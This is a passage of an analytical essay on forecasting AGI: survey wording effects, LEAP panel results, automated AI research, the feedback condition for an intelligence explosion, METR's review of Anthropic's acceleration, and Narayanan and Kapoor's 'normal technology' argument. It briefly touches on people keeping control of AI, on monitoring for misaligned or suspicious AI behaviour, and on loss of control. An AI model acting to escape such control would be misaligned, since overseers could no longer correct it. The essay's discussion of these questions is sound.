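AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views about AI. The difference between their answers must therefore come mainly from the questions they read, and does not imply that any individual respondent was inconsistent. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities.

Only the HLMI group had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The group asked about full automation may have allowed for wars or bans, but only a large risk of such disruption would explain the gap in dates. If respondents thought full automation by 2116 had an 80% chance in an undisturbed world, they would need to see a nearly 40% chance of a disruption that prevents it to lower their estimate to 50%.

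The order of the questions may have mattered more. Before dating full automation, respondents gave dates for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named one they thought would be among the last to become automatable. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job will probably answer with that job in mind, whereas it is easy to read "every task" without picturing any specific task. People also tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen. If ten occupations each had an independent 90% chance of being automatable by some year, the chance that all ten would be is only 35%.

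Respondents may also have read the questions differently from how the surveyors meant them. Perhaps they considered physical work for occupations but not for tasks. Or they may have estimated when employers would actually replace people, despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, argues that the contrast "makes no sense" and that researchers were probably thinking much more clearly about tasks than about occupations. He considers 2047 late but reasonable. One could also argue that the later date was better considered, since the people who gave it had just thought about particular jobs. The survey results don't settle the question, because they show only that the wording changed the answers.

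### Asking for a year or for a probability

Grace and colleagues also asked for forecasts in two forms. Half the respondents gave the number of years until they would assign a milestone a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The other half gave their probability that it would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI, the 50% point was 17 years away, in 2040, among those who gave years, and 34 years away, in 2057, among those who gave probabilities. The published date of 2047 gives the two methods equal weight, and nobody knows which is more accurate.

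A researcher with only a vague sense that HLMI is some way off could easily produce both results. If asked when the chance of HLMI will reach 50%, she might say in twenty years. If asked for the chance within twenty years, she might say 30%, because a low number feels cautious. Each answer sounds reasonable by itself, but the first implies that the second should be 50%.

The date also depends on how AI Impacts combines the answers. It fits a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers and then averages the curves, and 2047 is the year the average reaches 50%. That year can shift a lot when only a few people change their answers. If two of five researchers are certain of 2035 and three are certain of 2135, the average does not reach 50% until 2135. If one of the three switches to 2035, the average passes 50% that year, a century earlier.

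Real answers are spread more evenly, but the curve for full automation is flat enough to have a similar problem. It rises by 40 percentage points in the 79 years from 2037 to 2116, or about half a point a year. A five-point change in opinion therefore moves the date by roughly a decade, compared with two or three years for HLMI. This probably partly explains why the date for full automation fell by 48 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

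Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, advises against reporting a single median year. His reanalysis combines the answers about tasks and occupations and gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This 55-year range is a less misleading summary than either headline date, though it still averages the answers to two questions, and those answers conflict.

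The surveys are better at measuring changes in opinion, because AI Impacts has kept the questions almost identical since 2016. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, the expected wait for HLMI fell by more than the answer format can explain. Even the format that produces longer estimates gave 34 years in 2023, less than the combined figure of 37 years in 2022.

### The survey of December 2024

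AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (2026) reports the results of the next survey, and its full title describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". One of its forecasts has already proved too late. Todd reports that the researchers' median date for AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd also reports that OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier, and that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

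The surveys count a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to, so by that standard AI probably met the milestone even earlier. The forecast had also been moving in the wrong direction. In 2023, respondents had put the same milestone 27 years away, in 2050. (The two figures may come from different ways of combining the answers, so the change of four years is uncertain.)

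This miss was unusually large and concerns only one of the many tasks in the survey. It still bears on the date for HLMI, because AI researchers misjudged mathematics by almost three decades even though it is closer to their own work than most of the tasks that HLMI covers.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the survey that produced the date of 2050. The institute repeatedly surveys a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which lets it track how individuals change their minds. The experts are AI scientists, people in the AI industry, policy researchers and economists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

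LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. LEAP compares the system with people's performance in 2025, so the standard does not rise if AI helps workers improve.

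The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI, by this definition, would exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

News reports can easily leave out the assumption that AGI arrives this century, which makes the forecast sound earlier than it is. If there is an 80% chance of AGI this century and half of that chance falls before 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%. It reaches 50% in the late 2050s. The calculation is rough because the institute took the medians of separate answers, but it shows that the experts as a group did not think AGI was more likely than not by 2050.

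LEAP asked its panellists to forecast when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists, which is slightly different from forecasting when it will arrive. The panellists themselves decide whether AGI exists, whereas the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft needed an outside panel to decide. But the forecast date then includes the time panellists take to notice the system, test it and become convinced. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks the panel will be slow to agree should give a date later than 2040.

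LEAP's definition is easier to meet than HLMI. The system need not do physical work, can fail at a tenth of the tasks in each job, and can cost more than a person. Yet the LEAP experts' date was three years later than the one AI researchers had given for HLMI in 2023, even though AI had improved enormously in the meantime. The definitions cannot explain this, since the easier one should have produced an earlier date. The need for agreement among panellists may account for some of the gap. The two groups also differ, since LEAP includes economists and policy researchers.

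### Large effects before AGI

LEAP also asked how much AI would affect human society by 2040. Panellists answered on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which ranks technologies by importance. It puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("technology of the century"), agriculture at level 9 ("technology of the millennium") and the rise of humans at level 10.

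On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would be at level 8 by 2040, 24% at level 9 and 11% at level 10, which adds up to a 70% chance that it would be at least as important as electricity. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers, while the public expected less. Both expert groups had raised their estimates since the summer of 2025. Among experts who answered both times, the share who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%.

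These answers look odd beside the dates for AGI. The experts gave AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039 (a quarter of 80%), but gave a 35% chance that AI would be at least as important as agriculture by 2040. They seem to have thought that AI could transform society that much without any system the panel would call AGI. The comparison is imprecise because the social-impact figures are averages, which a few extreme answers can pull upward, while the AGI figures are medians. Still, the gap for electricity is so large that this difference is unlikely to account for it. If the experts are right, most of the change people associate with a "post-AGI world" could happen before AGI arrives.

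The panellists were fairly hopeful about those changes. Among experts, 57.5% expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, as did 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public. Most experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems and making difficult decisions. But 68.4% of experts and 66.7% of the public thought it would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

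### How recent forecasts turned out

Forecasts for 2050 cannot be checked yet, but some of LEAP's shorter ones can. When the eighth wave opened, METR's longest time horizon for software tasks, at 80% reliability, was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the wave opened and before it closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. This was most of the increase that the median expert had expected over eight months.

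Todd, a panel member, included the panel's forecasts in the October 2026 scoring, which found that most groups had underestimated how fast capabilities would improve. His own forecast for the FrontierMath test was more optimistic than most. He expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had already reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, well above every group's average, but AI scored 53% a year before that. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it passed $100 billion in July.

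Todd traces his early errors to two causes. He gave too much weight to the possibility that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would return to its older, slower trend. He also misread low test scores. On many tests, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a model with a poor score may be only a few doublings from a good one.

Forecasters who underestimated AI's capabilities were much more accurate about its short-term economic effects. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and Todd finds that there have been none.

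This record is a good reason to suspect that the forecast dates for AGI are too late, but it does not show by how much. Most of the scored questions concern benchmarks, which developers can aim at directly. But AGI in LEAP's sense requires success in every office occupation, including those for which nobody has written a good test. Eighteen months is also short enough that one stretch of fast progress can make every cautious forecaster look wrong at once.

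### What a distant date may mean

A late date for AGI may reflect a demanding definition. The median LEAP expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, but did not expect AGI until 2050. Much of that 20-year gap is probably due to the word "every" in the definition. A system that outperformed the best lawyers, accountants and engineers but not the best diplomats would not qualify. People who read the standard strictly can give a late date while expecting rapid progress, and the LEAP answers about society suggest that many did.

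There is also strong evidence that some respondents had no worked-out picture of how AI would develop, since the differences caused by the form of the answer are hard to explain otherwise. In the 2023 survey, the dates for 32 individual tasks were an average of one year earlier than in 2022, while the date for HLMI was 13 years earlier. The two need not move together, because HLMI depends on the slowest tasks rather than the average one, but a gap this wide suggests that few respondents had based their HLMI date on estimates for particular tasks.

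LEAP's results contain a similar puzzle. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert in the first wave gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would outcompete any software engineer, write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develop cures for cancer by itself. That is slightly more than the chance that the eighth wave's figures imply for AGI nine years later. (A reader of the announcement argued that the institute had misreported the answers to this question, so the 23% deserves some caution.)

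None of this is surprising given how people answer surveys. The 2023 survey took about 15 minutes, and only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts' *FAQ* recommends treating the answers as rough estimates. It also defends the survey's methods, with some justification. The 15% response rate was reasonable for a survey of this size, the invitation did not mention risk, and few people dropped out partway through. The results therefore probably represent what AI researchers would say, but this does not make the researchers' guesses more accurate.

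Some distant dates do express a definite prediction about AI. The best evidence is the answers to a question about which occupations would be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 responses, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56. These respondents had a concrete idea of what would be hard to automate, but it now looks like a poor guide, since AI has most clearly exceeded the forecasts in mathematics and programming. They may still be right about the jobs, if the judgement needed to choose problems and check results proves harder to automate than writing proofs and code.

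## Automated AI research as the turning point

Surveys about AGI usually ask when AI will be able to do most or all human work, but some forecasters care much more about when it will be able to do AI research. If AI can do the work of the people who build it, every improvement in AI also speeds up the search for the next one. The statistician I. J. Good described this possibility in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion".

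One reason to give this threshold more weight than others is that AI could reach it with a narrow set of abilities. AI research happens almost entirely on computers, so a system could do it well while being useless at surgery, diplomacy or assembling a model Ferrari. Once a system can do the research, its developer can run many copies. Cotra and Piper estimate in *Continuous doesn't mean slow* that a company whose AI could fully replace its employees could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold, and that these AI workers could develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year. Those systems could then work out how to do tasks the earlier ones couldn't, such as surgery. If this is right, when most other abilities arrive depends on when AI research is automated, and a definition of AGI that requires every ability will be met only after the important change has happened.

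People would also have little time to respond. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracies among the possible results and argues that people cannot always leave these problems to later AI systems.

The 100,000-fold workforce becomes available only when AI can fully do a researcher's job, and today's AI does just part of it.

### From the Automated Coder to superintelligence

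The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has tried to date each step of this process. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario whose two endings differ over whether people stay in control. Its forecasts follow a chain of milestones:

- An **Automated Coder** exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
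- A **Superhuman AI Researcher** can also do the rest of the research, including the choice of which experiments are worth running, a skill the group calls "research taste".
- A **Top-Expert-Dominating AI** is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group uses this as its definition of AGI.
- **Artificial superintelligence** is far better than the best people at virtually all of those tasks.

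Forecasters use the term "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. The group measures takeoff from the Automated Coder milestone.

The first milestone is defined by a choice that no company is likely to face, between giving up its engineers and giving up its AI. The milestone could therefore pass while thousands of engineers are still employed, and managers at the same company might disagree about whether it had. The advantage of the definition is that it concerns how useful AI is in a real workplace, which benchmark scores measure only indirectly.

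The group dates the milestones with a model that projects "effective compute", the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. In the model, effective compute grows faster as AI takes over more of the research. The model also needs an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires, which the group initially derived from METR's time horizons for software tasks.

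In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group brought its dates forward. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now thought time horizons were doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo, so he lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need at 80% reliability from three years to one.

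That last change moved the finishing line without saying anything about the speed of the runner. If time horizons double every four months, they take a little over six months to triple, so the lower requirement may account for about a third of Kokotajlo's shift. (This is a rough figure, because the model lets the doubling time shrink.)

The group later gave most weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, partly because it was unclear whether any time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simple version of the method tracks the uplift minus 1 and assumes that it doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months.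 Counting from mid-2026 puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in the spring of 2028.

The starting point is uncertain. A METR study measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 would delay the milestone by about a year. Anthropic's employees, by contrast, reported that their uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Such surveys are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case on the risks of automated research and criticised the company's reliance on a staff survey, citing the sample size, the framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

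The group also tried a third method, based on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is less impressive because the same people chose the inputs, and the group acknowledged that its members might have leaned towards estimates that confirmed their existing views. Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster, thought the model's forecast was overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. All of these dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government-imposed slowdown would not prove them wrong.

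### The feedback condition

Automating AI research would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion. Automated researchers might get faster while the remaining discoveries get harder, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

A single number, r, can express this. It is how many times research capability doubles when cumulative research effort (all the effort spent so far) doubles once. Suppose that AI does all the research, so that the effort spent each month is proportional to capability, and that the first doubling of capability takes 12 months.

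If r is 1.25, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.25), or 1.74, for each doubling of capability. The second doubling therefore takes 1.74 times as much new effort as the first, but the researchers now work twice as fast, so it takes only 1.74 ÷ 2 = 0.87 times as long, or 10.4 months. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much effort as the one before, so it takes longer even though the researchers work twice as fast. In general, each doubling lasts 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one.

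| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 14.3 | 12 | 10.4 |
| Third | 17.0 | 12 | 9.1 |
| Fourth | 20.2 | 12 | 7.9 |
| Time for ten doublings | 24.6 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Capability keeps growing in both cases, and ten doublings multiply it by about a thousand.

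Even the accelerating curve has no point at which AGI arrives. With r at 1.25, capability doubles by month 12, again by month 22, and again by month 32, and nothing distinguishes any of these dates from the others. The formula produces one exact date, about 7.7 years after the start, when the doubling time falls to zero and capability becomes infinite. Infinite capability is impossible, so the date shows only that at least one assumption must fail before then.

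No laboratory could recognize the moment when r itself passes 1 as a turning point at the time. The second doubling takes 12.4 months at an r of 0.95 and 11.6 months at 1.05, a difference too small for a laboratory to detect when measuring its own progress. A forecaster might work out years later that r passed 1 during a given period, as Brockman expects people to do for AGI.

### Diminishing returns, chips and experiments

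Evidence about r is poor because nobody records cumulative research effort, and the effects of better algorithms are hard to separate from those of bigger computers. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, estimated in 2025 that r for AI software could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of about 1.2. Values in that range could lead to either a rapid explosion or a quick loss of momentum.

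The history of computer chips shows that falling returns do not by themselves rule out an explosion. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Still, density doubled about twenty times while research effort doubled only a little more than four times, which suggests an r of around 5. But chip density does not measure research capability, and AI software may behave quite differently.

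The table also leaves out the chips and time that AI researchers need to test their ideas by training models. Suppose that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that doubling either one alone makes research only √2, or 1.41, times as fast. With the number of chips fixed and r at 1.25, the second doubling needs 1.74 times as much effort, but research is only 1.41 times as fast, so the doubling takes 14.8 months and progress slows down. Progress would accelerate under these conditions only if r were above 2.

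Developers are buying chips very quickly, which relaxes this limit. If computing power for experiments doubled whenever capability did, the original condition would apply again. More efficient algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments, and researchers with better judgment about what to test waste fewer of them. But a better algorithm does not make AI more capable until someone trains a new model with it. When the AI Futures Project added this delay to its forecasting model, very fast takeoffs became less likely.

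### Christiano's test and Yudkowsky's objection

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed using economic growth to tell a slow takeoff from a fast one. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. World output now grows at roughly 3% a year and takes more than twenty years to double, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be much faster than world output has ever grown.

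The test measures how smoothly growth rises. If the growth rate doubled every year, from 6% to 12%, 25%, 50% and 100%, output would more than double in the four years before growth hit 100%, and the takeoff would count as slow. If the rate instead tripled every year to reach 100%, output would grow by less than 60% in those four years, which would count as a fast takeoff.

Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of any important technology usually comes first. He argued that before AI can double the economy in one year, somebody will have AI that can double it in four years, and companies will have a strong incentive to sell it.

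Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects a sharper break, arguing partly from human evolution. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzees' and broadly similar in design, but only humans have built cities and visited the Moon, so a modest change seems to have had an enormous effect. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build a civilisation, so chimpanzees were never a serious early attempt at it. Because AI developers work directly towards useful systems, he expects them to find the intermediate stages.

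Yudkowsky also compares AI that improves itself with the first nuclear reactor. In Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team stacked layers of uranium and graphite, each of which slightly increased the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produced. The reaction died out while this number was below one and sustained itself once it was above one. The comparison suits the feedback condition fairly well, since a steady change in r can turn slowing progress into accelerating progress. But neutrons in Fermi's pile doubled within minutes, whereas AI capability takes months to double, which leaves more time to notice what is happening. AI progress also continues when r is below 1, while a reaction below its threshold dies out.

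Yudkowsky's third argument is that regulations, habits and slow purchasing could keep AI from raising economic output much while research inside the laboratories speeds up. The four-year doubling might then never come, because superintelligence would arrive first.

In 2021 the two men compared forecasts on whether AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that score in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky, but only by about two to one, and someone could expect fast progress in mathematics without expecting a sharp break in other fields.

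World output has not come near either of Christiano's growth rates, so his test has no result yet. People who expect AI to spread slowly doubt the test will ever have one. Yudkowsky's third argument looks stronger than it did in 2018, because there is now good evidence that AI research has sped up at one company and little sign of an effect on economic growth.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

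Most of that evidence comes from an investigation that METR carried out inside Anthropic without taking payment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, staffing, computing power and the use of AI.

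On 5 November METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

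Unreleased models affect the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump, Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. When METR included models from every developer, however, the speed-up fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

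METR's staff guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, they were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and they found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year. However, they found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model.

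Outsiders cannot check most of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason, that the information could speed up other developers, is plausible, but the public has to rely on METR's judgement for the two claims that matter most here: that AI caused the acceleration and that nothing obvious will stop it.

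A doubled pace also implies more help from AI than it may seem to. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backwards from METR's figure. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Months of faster progress have also used up the easier ideas, so Cotra's final estimate is that labour has sped up about ten times, as if each researcher did ten days of work in one.

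Anthropic's employees report a similar figure, about 12, although such self-reports have the weaknesses METR described in May. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, made a third, much lower estimate. He calculated an overall speed-up of more than two from coding agents alone, based on Anthropic's staff merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Some of his colleagues disagree. One reader replied to Kwa that they were testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often, because code had become easy enough to produce that they could write it for ideas that fail.

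None of these figures shows that r is above 1. AI could take over much of the routine work, double the pace once, and then contribute less and less as the remaining ideas got harder. Cotra's own reasoning implies that AI's help must keep growing just to hold the pace at its new level. To show an explosion, the pace would have to keep rising for several years by more than extra chips and staff could explain, but METR's data cover about one year. Still, the result surprised well-informed people. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

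Anthropic is probably not the only company whose research has sped up. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a similar effect in September, on the same holiday weekend that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a slowdown and mandatory safety rules. A company's description of its own work is weaker evidence than an outside assessment.

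### A threshold met on a forecast

Five days after METR's report, Anthropic announced in a filing to sell shares that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI that doubles the pace of progress. In April, Anthropic (2026) had clarified that this meant overall progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. By Cotra's arithmetic, the clarification made the threshold much harder to reach, because researchers' productivity would double long before the pace of capabilities progress did.

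*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that for the policy to apply, Anthropic must "observe or expect" such a doubling. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the change, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. Anthropic based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. One day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold.

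There are good reasons to count an expected acceleration, not just a proven one. Benchmarks measure finished models, so by the time they show an acceleration, the research behind it is months old. Anthropic admitted in the filing that it had previously failed to identify an acceleration until afterwards. A rule that required proof would take effect after the period in which it was supposed to protect people.

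The observed figures were also too close to the threshold to give a clear date. In August Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold, although Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned against this. Cotra thought by early November that Anthropic had crossed it. These views place the date in July, some time in the autumn or still in the future, and the benchmarks, with a confidence interval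 of 1.5 to 2.8, are too imprecise to show which is right.

The 10 November date therefore marks a change in Anthropic's expectations. OpenAI's charter promise to help a rival also depended on a forecast, but the Metaculus question on weak AGI can resolve to a date in the past.

A decision based on a forecast is hard to check. Meteorologists also issue hurricane warnings in advance, but they name a stretch of coast and a period of hours, so everyone later learns whether the storm came. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen. The company is also assessing itself, and its interests conflict, since faster progress may attract investors while declaring a danger may attract regulators.

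The consequences so far are mostly Anthropic's own plans. For AI at this level, the policy describes recording all critical development activity, using AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and testing models systematically for misalignment. It also makes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. In November the company was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. The policy required only a sincere expectation, so the threshold will still have been met on 10 November even if Anthropic's next models speed up progress by only 1.6 times.

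## The proposal to stop treating AGI as a milestone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argued in May 2025 that people should stop treating AGI as a milestone, because a declaration of AGI would give nobody a reason to act. Such a declaration would come with no list of measures to take, whereas Anthropic's safety policy at least had one for the threshold the company met in November 2026. Greg Brockman's remarks about an "AGI era" in September 2026 had about as little effect as Narayanan and Kapoor would have expected.

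### Why AGI would differ from the atomic bomb

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI would be hard to recognise and slow to take effect. They therefore reject the common description of the race for AGI as a new Manhattan Project. The atomic bomb was a milestone because nobody who saw the first explosion could doubt that it worked, and within weeks its use had helped to end a war.

AGI would be hard to recognise because every kind of definition fails as a test. Whether a system meets the economic definition in OpenAI's charter depends as much on the world around it as on the system itself. However much an AI system knows, it cannot outperform medical researchers if society does not let it run experiments on patients. Other definitions require real understanding, which nobody can observe directly. Definitions based on test scores fail because developers can raise the scores without making a system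 more useful. In May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought people could identify AGI only in retrospect. Four months later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that people might not know even then.

AGI would be slow to take effect because of diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy. Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into four stages: a company trains a model, somebody turns it into a product, people learn to use the product, and organisations and laws change around it. A better model does little to speed up the later stages. Institutions are especially unpredictable. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

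They also distinguish capability, which is how well a system solves the tasks people set it, from power, which is how far people let it act in the world. A bank can take a highly capable system's advice on loans without letting it move money. If people decide how much power to hand over, no level of capability marks the point at which they lose control. This assumes that people can keep withholding power from AI systems even when their competitors do not.

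Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the first country to build AGI would not gain a lasting lead, because rivals copy new methods within months and the real advantage comes from using them well. But their analysis leaves out military AI, and a lead of a few months could matter a great deal in an arms race like the one Gubrud feared.

An announcement of AGI could be useful even if its effects came slowly. If residents of a coastal town learned that the sea would rise by a metre over forty years, they would have good reason to start planning a wall. If a declaration of AGI reliably meant that machines could do most office work, an eighteen-year-old choosing what to study would want to know, however long employers took to respond. The declaration would be useless to her only if nobody could tell what it meant. The advice to ignore it therefore rests mainly on the vagueness of "AGI". Slow diffusion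 instead suggests that people would have time to act.

### Capability and consequences

Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AGI marks a discontinuity in either AI systems or their effects, but they rely mostly on the claim about effects. They write in their guide that they expect slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, and some of them adopted this view. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that these converts had misunderstood it, because neither one weak release nor a breakthrough the next day would be a reason to accept or reject it.

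By that standard, the benchmark records and mathematical proofs of 2026 do not affect the argument. The drawback is that almost no laboratory result can count against it, because it depends on what people do with AI afterwards, which takes much longer to observe.

Narayanan and Kapoor make one important exception in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), a joint statement with three of the people behind the *AI 2027* scenario. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything they do, but faster and more cheaply. All five agree that if somebody developed and deployed such AI within a decade, "things would not be normal at all".

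Narayanan and Kapoor therefore accept that some kind of AI would have drastic consequences, but they deny that it could be developed in a laboratory alone. They argue that strong AGI would have to learn from use in the real world, so it could develop no faster than that feedback allowed. This claim about capability could turn out to be false. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI research will start to accelerate itself within two to ten years and make such limits irrelevant.

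Both sides signed a forecast that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That already looks too cautious, because AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by September 2026. Mathematics doesn't require laboratories or patients, so the forecast may prove more accurate in medicine or chemistry.

### The test case of software

In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (June 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor applied their argument to programming, where AI is furthest advanced and few regulations slow its use. They cite a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases of finished software. They argue that this is because AI has mainly sped up writing code, while engineers still have to decide what to build, check the result and take responsibility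 for it.

The numbers fit this explanation well. Suppose writing code takes a quarter of the time on a project, which is within the 9% to 61% range that Narayanan and Kapoor quote from earlier research. If AI makes coding eight times as fast and changes nothing else, the project takes 78% as long as before, and a team can finish 28% more projects in the same time. Even if coding were instant, the team could finish only 33% more.

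But the other three quarters may not stay fixed. Anthropic's engineers also merged eight times as much code as before. METR judged that the company was improving its models about twice as fast, although coding was only one of the causes. A firm that reorganises itself around AI can probably gain more than the average team on GitHub.

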